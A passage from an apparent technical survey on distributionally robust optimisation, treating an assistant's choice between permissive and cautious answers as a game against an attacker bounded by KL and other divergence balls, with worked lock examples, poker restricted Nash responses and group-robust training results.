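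Papamichalis and colleagues find a result of the same form for network models. Under squared error, a small radius C raises the worst-case risk from R to about R(1 + 2√C). Their estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so the squared error has a variance of about 2R², and √(2C · variance) gives the increase of 2R√C.

In the lock example, the approximation works at small radii and then fails badly for the permissive answer.

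| Radius, nats | Permissive, exact | Permissive, approximate | Cautious, exact | Cautious, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| 0.471 | 0.767 | 0.862 | 0.842 | 0.856 |

In the last row, the approximation still favours the permissive answer. It would switch to the cautious one only at a radius of 0.55 nats, almost three times the correct value.

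The approximation is inaccurate here because burglars are rare enough to add little to the variance, yet each one destroys almost the entire value. It replaces the exponential tilt with a straight line, under which an outcome's probability grows in proportion to how far its value lies below the mean. At 0.471 nats, that line raises the malicious share to 9.3%, while the true worst attacker reaches 20.7%. The expansion assumes that the possible losses are small compared with λ. Here the approximate λ is 0.117, and the value after a burglary lies 0.972 below the mean, more than eight times as much. Rare, severe harm is the usual worry with an attacker, and the approximation underestimates it.

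### Other divergences

KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the probability ratio under the baseline:

D_f(q‖p) = Σ p(z) f(q(z)/p(z)), with f(1) = 0

KL corresponds to f(t) = t ln t − t + 1. Duchi and Namkoong state one dual formula for the whole family. They write it for losses, and in terms of values it becomes

robust value = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ E_p[f\*((η − v)/λ)] }

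where f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. The extra variable η comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and it works as a reference level for the values. The worst attacker multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by the slope of f\* at (η − v)/λ, so the choice of f decides how sharply the attacker favours bad outcomes. For KL, f\*(s) = exp(s) − 1, whose slope is exponential, and maximising over η gives back the earlier formula.

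**Chi-squared.** The slope is now a straight line that stops at zero. As long as no outcome's probability reaches zero, the robust value is exactly

mean − √(ρ · variance)

with the radius measured without the factor of ½. This is the approximation from the last section with ρ in place of 2ρ. The linear attacker who was a poor stand-in for the KL attacker is the true worst attacker in a chi-squared ball of twice the radius. At larger radii the attacker may drop the best outcomes altogether. The formula of Duchi and Namkoong then becomes

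max over η of { η − √(1 + ρ) · √(E_p[max(η − v, 0)²]) }

and only outcomes worse than η count. A penalty on variance would also punish a policy for unusually good results, but this version ignores them.

Under a density-ratio cap, an attacker can give each outcome at most c times its baseline probability. Its best response is to assign that maximum to the worst outcomes, then the next worst, until the probabilities sum to 1. The robust value is therefore the average over the worst 1/c of baseline outcomes, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). With a cap of 10, the worst tenth of the traffic consists of all the burglars and all the careless homeowners, so the robust value is 0.72 for the permissive answer and 0.79 for the cautious one. Every attacker under the cap also lies in the KL ball of radius ln c, so the KL guarantee at that radius applies too, but it is usually lower than the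 CVaR.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that any f-divergence guarantee is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs, as if the size of the disadvantaged group were random. They add that it is hard to say precisely which group sizes a given radius protects.

**Total variation.** The attacker takes a share ρ of the probability away from the best outcomes and moves it to the single worst one. The result combines a CVaR with the worst value:

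(1 − ρ) × average of the worst 1 − ρ of outcomes + ρ × worst value

If the ball allows outcomes that the baseline never produces, the worst value is taken over those outcomes too, and the designer has to supply it from outside the data. The contamination ball has an even simpler formula, (1 − ε) × mean + ε × worst value, because the attacker cannot choose which part of the baseline to replace.

The following table gives the point on each scale at which the cautious answer becomes the better guarantee.

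| Limit on the attacker | Switch to the cautious answer | Malicious share in the worst mix for the permissive answer at that point |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.189 nats | 11.3% |
| Chi-squared, without the ½ | 1.11 | 10.0% |
| Density-ratio cap | 5.9 | 5.9% |
| Total variation | 0.104 | 11.4% |
| Contamination | 0.106 | 11.5% |

Under four of the five, the permissive answer is acceptable until burglars make up roughly a tenth of the traffic. The cap differs because it applies equally to every kind of sender. Careless homeowners can exceed half the traffic under the cap before burglars can reach 10%. The permissive answer loses value on those homeowners, and the cautious answer gains slightly relative to it.

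For small radii, Papamichalis and colleagues convert a radius C for an f-divergence to an approximate KL radius of C/f″(1), where f″ is the second derivative of f. For chi-squared, f″(1) = 2, so a radius of 0.02 acts like 0.01 nats. Total variation has no such conversion, because its f has a kink at 1.

### Pinsker's bound

Sometimes a designer knows the baseline average and the range of possible values but not how the values are distributed. Pinsker's inequality, which links the two most common measures, still gives a guarantee:

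TV(q, p) ≤ √(KL(q‖p)/2)

Moving a share of probability from one outcome to another can lower the average by at most that share times the range of values, so an attacker in a KL ball can cost the defender at most

range × √(ρ/2)

The permissive answer has a range of 1, so its guarantee at 0.471 nats is 0.972 − 0.485 = 0.487, far below the exact value of 0.767. The cautious answer has a range of only 0.2, and its value falls from 0.842 to 0.792.

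Pinsker's bound is closely related to the mean-variance formula. It equals √(2ρ) times half the range, which is the largest standard deviation that values within the range can have. A baseline has that standard deviation only if it splits evenly between the best and worst outcomes, so the bound is much too pessimistic for a baseline on which things usually go well. The permissive answer has a standard deviation of 0.113, while the bound uses 0.5.

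At 2 nats the Pinsker bound allows a loss equal to the full range, so from there on it is vacuous for any baseline. It becomes vacuous earlier when the baseline average is below the top of the range, at about 1.9 nats for the permissive answer. The ball still excludes many attackers at 2 nats, where the exact robust values are 0.41 for the permissive answer and 0.77 for the cautious one. When the Pinsker bound is vacuous, it is therefore worth calculating the tilted distribution, if the data allow it, before giving up on a guarantee.

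### Losses without an exponential moment

The KL formula contains the average of exp(loss/λ), which is finite in the lock example because all the values lie between 0 and 1. When losses have no upper limit and very large ones are too common under the baseline, this average is infinite for every λ. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst case over a KL ball is then infinite too.

This happens however small the radius is. Suppose the loss is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so nothing looks alarming, and the mean-variance formula puts the worst case at a radius of 0.01 nats at about 1.62. But an attacker can pick a threshold x and make losses above it more likely. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare the event was, while the damage grows with x itself:

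| Threshold x | Baseline probability | Probability the attacker can reach with 0.01 nats | Increase in the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 0.08% | at least 0.79 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.03% | at least 309 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.02% | at least 190,000 |

The attacker can raise the threshold to do any amount of damage without leaving the ball. The same problem affects language models whose reward scores have heavy-tailed errors.

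Some other divergences keep the worst case finite under weaker conditions on the baseline than KL. Duchi and Namkoong show that a chi-squared ball needs only a finite second moment, so in this example a radius of 0.02 raises the average loss by no more than 0.122. A density-ratio cap needs only a finite mean. Total variation needs a stronger condition than KL, because if the loss is unbounded, an attacker can move a fixed share of probability to arbitrarily large losses, which makes the worst case infinite.

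A designer who estimates the robust value from logs will not see when it is infinite, because the average over a finite log is always finite and the KL formula still returns a reasonable-looking number. Bounded values have a milder version of the same problem. A log of 100 requests has a 37% chance of containing no burglar. In that case, no matter how large the radius, the formula would never value the permissive answer below 0.8, its value for a careless sender.

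## How the defender optimises against that response

The last section covered the worst attacker for one fixed policy. To find the best policy, the defender has to search over policies, and the worst attacker changes with each one. How hard this search is depends mostly on whether the centre of the divergence ball moves.

### The order of play with a fixed centre

Let π(a) be the probability that the defender gives answer a. Its average value against attacker q is

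V(π, q) = Σ π(a) q(z) v(a, z)

summed over answers and outcomes. This is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are held fixed. The ball is convex, since any mixture of two attackers inside it is also inside it. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for finite games and Sion generalised, then gives

max over π of min over q of V = min over q of max over π of V

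The defender commits first on the left side, and the attacker commits first on the right. The two sides are equal, so a defender that may randomise loses nothing by revealing its policy in advance.

In the lock example at a radius of 0.189 nats, a defender limited to a single answer guarantees 0.8618 whichever answer it picks. If it picks the permissive answer at random 29% of the time, it guarantees 0.8632, which is also the most it could get if it saw the attacker's mix of senders before choosing. Randomising gains very little, and only for radii between about 0.179 and 0.247 nats. The defender should always be permissive below that range and always be cautious above it.

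The defender sometimes has to randomise to get the best guarantee. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives an example in which a decision maker sees the results of two medical tests, does not know how their errors are correlated, and chooses among three actions. The best strategy guarantees a value of 1.55 and randomises when both tests are negative. If the decision maker always takes the same action in that case, whichever action it is, some correlation brings the value below 1.55.

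The theorem assumes that the attacker moves before it learns how the coin landed. For this reason, *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes allowing randomisation as a change in the timing of the game. The assumption can easily fail for an assistant. Under the 29% policy, a burglar who may ask the lock question three times gets at least one permissive answer about 65% of the time, so the guarantee of 0.8632 no longer holds.

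Some defenders can't or don't want to randomise. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) concentrates on high-stakes decisions of this kind. The defender must then choose one policy from a list, and committing first can leave it worse off, as in the 0.8618 above. It also can't recover a robust policy by finding the attacker's best mix and responding to it. At 0.189 nats, both answers are equally good against that mix, so the defender has no reason to prefer either.

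A neural network can randomise, but the policies it can represent usually don't form a convex set, and the defender's value is not concave in the network's parameters. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that an equilibrium may not exist under these conditions, and that updating both players by gradient steps may not find one even if it does. This makes the search for the best policy less reliable, but the formula for robust value is still correct for any policy the search produces.

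### A centre that moves with the defender

When the baseline is the defender's own policy, as in the fine-tuning problem of Sabbaghi and colleagues, the attacker's options depend on π and the argument above no longer applies. For a single prompt and a fixed temperature, the defender maximises

−λ ln E_π[exp(−v/λ)]

The average inside the logarithm is linear in π. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so the minus sign makes the whole expression convex in π. This is why an even mix of answers worth 0 and 1 scored only 0.20 at λ = 0.3 in the last section, rather than the 0.5 a linear function would give. Fixing the radius does not remove the convexity, because the maximum of convex functions over λ is also convex.

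A convex function on a set of probability distributions has its maximum at a corner, where the defender always gives the same answer. If the objective has no other terms, the robust policy is therefore to give the best answer every time, which is also the optimal policy without an attacker. No attacker in the ball can change that policy, because adding any other answer would make the divergence infinite.

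Real training subtracts a penalty κ·KL(π‖π_ref) for moving away from a reference model. This adds a concave term to the convex robust value, and the sum can have several peaks. Suppose the reference model gives the good answer 1% of the time, κ is 0.2 and λ is 0.3. The ordinary objective, average value minus the penalty, has one peak, at 60% good answers. The robust objective has a low peak at 4.4%, with value 0.007, and a higher one at essentially 100%, with value 0.079. Training that starts from the reference and takes small steps uphill stops at 4.4%. In this two-answer case, the robust objective is concave only when κ is at least about 1.95.

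Sabbaghi and colleagues rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum over λ, so the problem becomes a joint maximisation over λ and the policy. The two maximisations can be done in either order, but swapping them doesn't remove the extra local maxima. Their method, FRPO, treats λ as a setting to tune.

### When the ball changes nothing

Suppose the attacker chooses only which prompts arrive, while the defender can answer each prompt separately and knows the value r(x, y) of every answer y to every prompt x. Let y\*(x) be the best answer to x. For any attacker distribution q and any other policy π,

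Σ q(x) r(x, y\*(x)) ≥ Σ q(x) r(x, π)

because the inequality holds prompt by prompt. The same policy is best against every attacker, so the radius has no effect on what the defender should do. It affects only the value that the defender can promise.

This would be the case in the lock example if each kind of sender used different words. The assistant would then give ordinary senders the permissive answer and burglars the cautious one, and the choice would not matter for careless senders.

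| Policy | Average under the baseline | Robust value at 0.471 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive to everyone | 0.972 | 0.767 |
| Cautious to everyone | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| Best answer for each kind of sender | 0.979 | 0.896 |

Telling the senders apart adds only 0.007 to the best average under the baseline, but it adds 0.054 to the best guarantee at a divergence bound of 0.471 nats. A designer defending against a bounded attacker may therefore gain more from better information about intent than from a more robust way of guessing.

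In the original example, the divergence ball matters because the defender can't tell the sender's intent from a single text. It also matters when the model has limited capacity. A model too small to treat two prompts differently has to trade one off against the other, and the right tradeoff depends on how common each prompt is.

The ball can also affect the defender's best policy when the prompts share a regularisation penalty. Suppose the defender is penalised by κ·KL(π‖π_ref) averaged over the baseline's prompts, while its reward is averaged over the attacker's. On a prompt that the attacker makes three times as common, the reward counts three times as much against the same penalty. If κ = 1, the two possible answers differ in value by 1, and π_ref picks each half the time, then the defender gives the better answer 73% of the time at the prompt's normal frequency and 95% at triple that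 frequency. If the penalty is also averaged over the attacker's prompts, the frequencies cancel and the ball no longer affects the defender's best policy.

Finite data is the remaining reason. A defender that estimates values from logs knows least about rare prompts, and a robust objective gives those prompts more weight. This also amplifies the noise in their estimated values, so the robust policy is not necessarily better.

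### Tilted weights or an explicit attacker

One of the two main ways to train against the worst case is to substitute the dual formula, which removes the need for a separate attacker model. For a fixed λ, the gradient of the robust value is the ordinary gradient averaged under the tilted distribution. The defender draws examples from the baseline, computes its value v on each, weights them in proportion to exp(−v/λ) and takes a gradient step. For the permissive answer at λ = 0.3, an ordinary sender gets a weight of 0.74, a careless one 1.4 and a burglar 20.7.

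This takes little compute, but a few examples get much of the weight. In a batch of 100 with one burglar, the burglar supplies about a fifth of the gradient's weight, and many batches contain no burglar. The logarithm also biases the batch estimate of the robust value upward. Michel and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the normalising constant Z over several recent batches. They risk underestimating Z if they average too few batches, and they use weights from an outdated model if they average too many.

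The other approach trains the attacker as a separate model, as in attacker-defender training of language models. Michel and colleagues use a generative text model as the attacker, first training it to imitate the training data. They train the defender on real examples, weighting each by the probability the attacker assigns it divided by the probability the initial model assigned it. They don't use text generated by the attacker because a poor attacker would produce nonsense, and the defender would learn from it.

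They also found the KL limit too hard to enforce directly and replaced it with a penalty at a fixed temperature. The attacker then has to approximate the tilted distribution. Minimising KL from the attacker to that target gave very noisy gradients, so they minimise it in the other direction, which they call a rather crude approximation. In effect, the attacker learns to imitate exponentially weighted training examples, which makes the two approaches more alike than they look. The main difference is that a generative attacker has to express its reweighting through patterns in the text, so it can't easily single out one mislabelled example.

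Michel and colleagues built a sentiment task in which 95% of the negative training reviews, and only 5% of the positive ones, begin with "so,". A classifier that relies on that word can do well on average but fail on the reviews that break the pattern. They report that their method produced more robust models than comparable methods did, both on this task and on toxicity detection, where they did not give it the demographic groups used in the evaluation.

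An explicit attacker that has not finished learning makes the defender look safer than it is. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study games in which both players are penalised for diverging from a reference policy, and they prove that a player's shortfall equals the penalty coefficient times its KL divergence from its best response. For the permissive answer at λ = 0.3, an attacker that never leaves the baseline gives a penalised value of 0.972, while the true minimum is 0.909. The difference is 0.3 times the attacker's divergence of 0.21 nats from its best response. Their games also have a unique equilibrium, because the penalties make the objective strictly curved in each player's policy. This uniqueness does not extend to the parameters of a neural network.

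### A fixed penalty and a fixed radius

Both approaches usually fix λ instead of the radius. A given λ corresponds to a different radius under each policy, as in the lock example, so the protection it gives shifts as training changes the policy.

Suppose a designer wants protection at a radius of 0.471 nats. The designer calculates that λ = 0.3 matches this radius for the permissive answer, then keeps λ at 0.3 while training a policy that may randomise. The best policy against that penalty gives the permissive answer 71% of the time. Its worst attacker moves only 0.181 nats, so the policy is optimal for that smaller radius. At 0.471 nats it guarantees 0.790, whereas always giving the cautious answer would guarantee 0.842.

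The remedy is to adjust λ as training proceeds. The derivative of the dual formula with respect to λ is

KL(q\*‖p) − ρ

so the designer raises λ when the tilted attacker is outside the ball and lowers it when the attacker has radius to spare. Michel and colleagues keep the temperature fixed and check afterwards. When they compare trained models, they discard every saved attacker whose estimated divergence exceeds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and judge each model by its worst loss against the rest.

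Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare fixed and learned penalty weights on three simulated walking and hopping robots. Their attacker is limited by how much it can corrupt the robot's observations rather than by a KL ball, but the question of how to set the penalty's weight is the same. One of their methods constrains the policy to keep improving its worst case, and the other two limit the gap between normal and attacked performance. They tested each method on each robot with 2,328 trained attackers. The table gives the lowest return across three families of attack, where higher is better.

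| Method with a fixed weight, and its learned counterpart | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg → RaC-SA | 3,796 → 4,802 | 1,129 → 1,074 | 401 → 3,866 |
| Radial with SA-Reg → RaC-Radial | 4,614 → 3,728 | 1,054 → 1,487 | 3,977 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg → RaC-Mono | 4,397 → 4,670 | 1,151 → 1,157 | 4,444 → 1,603 |

The learned weight did better in six of the nine comparisons, and some differences were very large in both directions. The learned versions also rescale the gradients, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning the weight. The designer still has to choose how much lost performance to tolerate, but that limit is easier to interpret than a penalty coefficient. A stricter limit was not always safer. When Andam and colleagues tightened it from 20% to 10%, the return of RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah under one family of attacks fell from 4,680 to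 888.

### Restricted Nash responses in poker

In poker, hidden cards are a form of hidden intent, so the ball matters. Johanson and colleagues solve the modified game described earlier, in which a hidden coin toss makes the opponent follow a model with probability p (1 − ε in the earlier notation) and otherwise lets it play freely. They call the defender's equilibrium strategy in this game a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

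Since the modified game is still an ordinary two-player game, existing solvers can solve it. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands to reduce this to about 6 billion. Each response then took less than a day to compute on one 2.4 GHz processor.

They also prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model. Exploitability is how much a perfect adversary can win beyond what it would win from an equilibrium player. The proof is short. A restricted Nash response maximises

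p × (value against the model) + (1 − p) × (value against a perfect adversary)

A strategy that did better against the model without being more exploitable would have a higher total, which is a contradiction. Varying p therefore traces the best available trade-off between the two goals.

For the main experiment, they built a response to each of seven programs and chose p so that each response's exploitability was close to 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They compared these responses with best responses to models of the same programs. The table gives winnings in the same unit. The last two columns show each strategy's worst result against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium player.

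| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, worst other result | Restricted response, worst other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −231 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | −97 | −28 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | −701 | −45 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | −557 | −29 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | −89 | −20 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | −109 | −24 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | −50 | −11 |

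Playing safely reduces winnings by nearly three quarters against the weakest programs, but hardly at all against the three S programs. The restricted responses also do better when the model is slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 are close relatives, and the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 105 for the restricted response. But averaged over all eight opponents, the restricted responses won between 43 and 78, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium player, so most of the benefit comes from facing the modelled program or a similar one.

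A player rarely knows which opponent it will meet, so Johanson and colleagues also let a learning algorithm switch among four responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, switching among restricted responses won more than near-equilibrium play did, while switching among best responses did poorly.

These results depend on a good model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built models of a mildly flawed program from limited observations. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses more exploitable and less profitable against the real program. Even a million games that the program had played against itself were useless as data, because they never reached many of the situations that a counter-strategy creates, and the model filled those gaps with a default action.

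Their solution replaces the single p with a separate one for each situation. If the designer has seen the opponent act n times in some situation, one version forces it to follow the model there with probability

P_max · n/(s + n)

where s is a constant and P_max is a ceiling that the designer sets. Where n is zero the opponent is completely free, so the defender prepares for the worst wherever it has no data. The responses built this way stopped overfitting the model and still profited from self-play data. A linear version of the rule gained very little from 100 games, but for P_max below 1 it became only marginally more exploitable. A single radius for the whole baseline hides this difference between well-observed and unobserved behaviour.

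In larger games, the defender can search only a few moves ahead. Earlier robust methods assumed perfect play beyond that point and so missed later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* uses the opponent model there as well. In a tiny game of Battleships against an opponent that always left one corner until last, this raised the win rate from 25% to 100% when the defender fully trusted the model and searched one or two opponent moves ahead. In a small poker game with p above 0.2, the method also beat its robust predecessor and came very close to the exact restricted Nash response.

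### Regularising the defender's own policy

The penalty κ·KL(π‖π_ref) on the defender's own policy also gives a kind of robustness, against a different attacker. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues prove this in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Maximising average reward minus the penalty is equivalent to a game in which an adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, subject to

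Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/κ) ≤ 1

The adversary's best choice is Δ(a) = κ ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)], which lowers the reward of actions that the defender takes more often than the baseline policy does. Under any reward change that satisfies the constraint, the defender's average reward is at least the value of its penalised objective. A larger κ protects against larger changes but lowers the reward that the defender can guarantee.

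In the lock example, let the rewards be the baseline averages, 0.972 for the permissive answer and 0.889 for the cautious one, with an even split between the two as the reference and κ = 0.1. The defender then gives the permissive answer 70% of the time. The adversary lowers that answer's reward by 0.033 and raises the cautious answer's by 0.050, so both are worth 0.939. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, under a KL penalty, the adversary always equalises the rewards of the actions the optimal policy uses. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a reward while avoiding water. Near the goal, the adversary makes the correct move less rewarding and the moves towards the water more rewarding.

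The constraint rules out lowering every reward at once, because each exponential would then exceed 1 and so would their average. Replacing ordinary senders with burglars lowers the value of both answers, so this penalty never protects against it. Regularising a policy towards a reference model protects against errors in the relative rewards of its actions, but protecting against a worse mix of people still requires a separate divergence ball around the distribution of senders.

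## What carries over from distributionally robust optimisation

Most of the mathematics in the last two sections comes from DRO, a field that grew up around problems with no attacker in them. The standard DRO problem is

min over x of [ max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[loss(x, Z)] ]

A decision maker picks x, then an unknown quantity Z takes a value. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of Z that the decision maker considers plausible. Reversing the sign of the loss gives the max-min problem of the bounded attacker, and the terms of the two problems correspond one to one.

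| Term in DRO | Term in the attacker game |
|---|---|
| Decision | Defender's policy |
| Loss | Value, with the sign reversed |
| Nature | Attacker |
| Nominal or reference distribution | Baseline |
| Ambiguity set, or uncertainty set | Divergence ball |
| Nature's subproblem | Finding the attacker's best response |
| Worst-case expected loss | Robust value, with the sign reversed |

The problem closely matches distributionally robust optimisation only when the centre of the ball is fixed. If the centre is the defender's own policy, as in the fine-tuning problem, the ambiguity set changes with the decision and many standard results no longer apply.

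### From robust control to machine learning

One line of this work began with engineers who did not fully trust their models of the machines they controlled. Duchi and Namkoong cite Petersen and colleagues, who designed controllers for the worst case when a KL ball describes the uncertainty in a system's dynamics. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics, where an investor or policymaker doubts a model of the economy. The detection-error method for setting the radius comes from this work in economics.

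Economists also studied worst cases to explain why people avoid unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people bet on either an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or one whose mix they don't know. Many prefer the known urn even though the other may offer equal or better odds. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a theory in which people maximise their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues regard this theory as a theoretical foundation of DRO.

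In operations research, robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, optimises for the worst single value of the unknown quantity and ignores how likely that value is. Early distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) was less extreme because it typically fixed the mean and perhaps the variance of the distribution and let everything else vary. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always contained implausible ones. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed using balls around a reference distribution instead, which a designer can shrink until only the reference is left. Machine-learning researchers use the same balls to train models for data that may differ from the training data.

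The opponent in this work is usually imaginary. It represents an engineer's or economist's uncertainty, or a change in the population, and nobody expects it to choose the worst distribution on purpose.

### The certificate, duality and convexity

DRO mainly gives a defender a guarantee that their average value is at least the robust value if the attacker's true distribution lies in the ball. Duality carries over unchanged for any fixed policy, so the robust value over a KL ball can still be found by searching over a single number when the opponent is real. Convexity carries over only in part. If the ball's centre is fixed, the robust value is a minimum of functions that are linear in the defender's probabilities, so it is concave in those probabilities and every local maximum is global. Concavity is no longer guaranteed when the robust value is treated as a function of a neural network's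 parameters, or when the ball moves with the defender.

A recent application comes very close to the lock example. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, considers a welfare or medical programme that must decide whom to treat, using records from one population and serving another. With τ(x) for the average benefit of treating a person with characteristics x, and π(x) equal to 1 for treatment and 0 for none, the problem is

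max over π of min over q in the ball of E_q[(2π(x) − 1) τ(x)]

Nature can change who turns up but not how a given person responds. The ball affects the choice here only because the rule has to be simple or because the planner must estimate τ from limited records, as with prompts that the defender can answer one by one. Mandal tested the method on partly synthetic data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, training on some counties and testing on others chosen to differ from them. The robust rules did better than rules that maximise average benefit, and remained competitive when the counties did not differ.

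### What sample size can and cannot tell the designer

When sampling error is the only doubt about the baseline, the two rules given earlier choose a radius so that the ball covers the truth with a stated probability. A smaller ball is enough if the designer wants a bound on one policy's average value. Duchi and Namkoong describe earlier work in which the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the robust value serves as a confidence bound on the true average. The mean-variance approximation explains why. With a KL radius of c/n, it becomes

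robust value ≈ mean − √(2c) × standard deviation / √n

Setting c to 1.35 makes √(2c) about 1.645, which gives the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound. For the permissive answer and a log of 1,000 requests, the radius is 0.00135 nats and the bound is 0.966. The earlier radius for a log of that size, 0.003 nats, is larger because it covers the whole mix of senders.

With a million requests, the radius falls to 0.00000135 nats and the bound rises to 0.9718. Shrinking the radius as the log grows is right for sampling error, but a longer log does not restrain an attacker.

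Duchi and Namkoong therefore keep the radius fixed when they want protection against change, and they call how to choose the divergence and radius an important open question. One suggestion they make is to split the data into validation sets that differ from one another, for instance by outcome, and choose a radius that works well across them, using variation within the data as a proxy for future variation.

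A fixed radius also makes learning harder. Duchi and Namkoong study f-divergences in which f(t) grows like t^k for large t, with k above 1. The learned model's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable at a rate of about

n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)), where k\* = k/(k − 1)

and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the hardest cases. For chi-squared divergence, k is 2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With k = 1.25, it takes 32 times as much. KL is the limit as k falls to 1, where the exponent goes to zero.

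This is because a KL attacker can exploit events too rare to show up in the log. For example, within a radius of 0.3 nats, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 3.2%. Mandal obtains a rate of about n^(−1/2) for KL balls as well, under assumptions that include bounded outcomes. Such a rate cannot hold uniformly over all baselines, because the probability the attacker can give a harm falls only very slowly as the harm becomes rarer under the baseline.

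### An attacker who reacts

Natural changes in next year's customers do not depend on the defender's policy, but an attacker may read the policy before choosing how to act. The max-min formula already allows the worst case to depend on the policy, so the certificate covers an attacker who reacts to it but stays inside the ball.

Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that robust training is not guaranteed to beat ordinary training under shifts other than the worst one. Someone planning for a change in the population may therefore give up performance to guard against a shift that never comes. A defender has more reason to accept that loss, because an attacker is looking for the worst shift.

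Past variation, however, is worse evidence about the radius when the opponent reacts to the policy, because deviations measured under one policy may not bound those under another. Suppose an assistant has always given the cautious answer about locks, and the malicious share has never risen above 2% in any month. A designer might set the radius at 0.004 nats, the divergence of a 2% share from a 1% baseline. But burglars had little to gain from asking while the answer was cautious. If the designer uses this radius to certify a permissive policy and the share then rises to 10%, the divergence is 0.144 nats, more than thirty times the radius.

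### When robust training returns the same classifier

Robust training has also had less effect in practice than one might expect from the theory. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found one reason in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Suppose a classifier is either right or wrong on each example, and its error rate under the baseline is e. An attacker in an f-divergence ball does the most damage by making every mistake more likely by the same factor, so the largest error it can cause depends only on e and the radius. With a KL radius of 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 38% and one of 10% becomes 50%. A lower baseline error always means a lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100% and the classifiers tie. The classifier with the lowest baseline error is therefore still a best choice against this attacker, although the error that can be guaranteed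 is higher.

The same reasoning applies to a language model when a designer scores each reply only as harmful or harmless. Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 1% of requests of every kind. Model B gives them to 90% of requests in one category, which makes up 1% of traffic, and to none elsewhere, so its overall rate is 0.9%. At a radius of 0.471 nats, an attacker who can reweight individual requests and replies can raise A's rate to 21.3% and B's to 20.7%, so B still looks slightly safer. If the attacker can change only how common each category is, A stays at 1% while B reaches 19.2%.

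In the unrestricted ball, the attacker can pick out the 1% of cases in which A fails, even if nothing about the request predicts the failure. Few real attackers could do this in a single attempt. The lock example avoids this problem because its attacker can change only the mix of senders and its values are graded.

Classifiers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and Hu and colleagues extend the result to several of these. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a restricted model, any point where robust training converges is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises the worst mistakes more heavily, which gives outliers such as mislabelled examples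 more influence. These results concern a classifier's error rate. Robust training can make a regression model more robust if the model trains and tests on the same loss, though it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

Their remedy is to restrict the ball to the proportions of known groups, which the designer has to supply. They tested it with linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. The table gives the worst-case error, in percent, when class proportions may shift within that radius.

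| Data | Ordinary training | Unrestricted ball | Ball over class proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Adult | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| MNIST | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

The restricted ball improved on ordinary training in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which also include shifts between subcategories, and the unrestricted ball improved on it in two. The test favours the restricted method, since it measures exactly the kind of shift that the method trained against. The protection also raised the ordinary error on the Letter data from 14.3% to 19.3%.

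### Models that fit all their training data

Knowing the groups is not always enough. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained large networks to minimise the loss of the worst group, a method called group DRO. Each group combined a label with a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the label is hair colour, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

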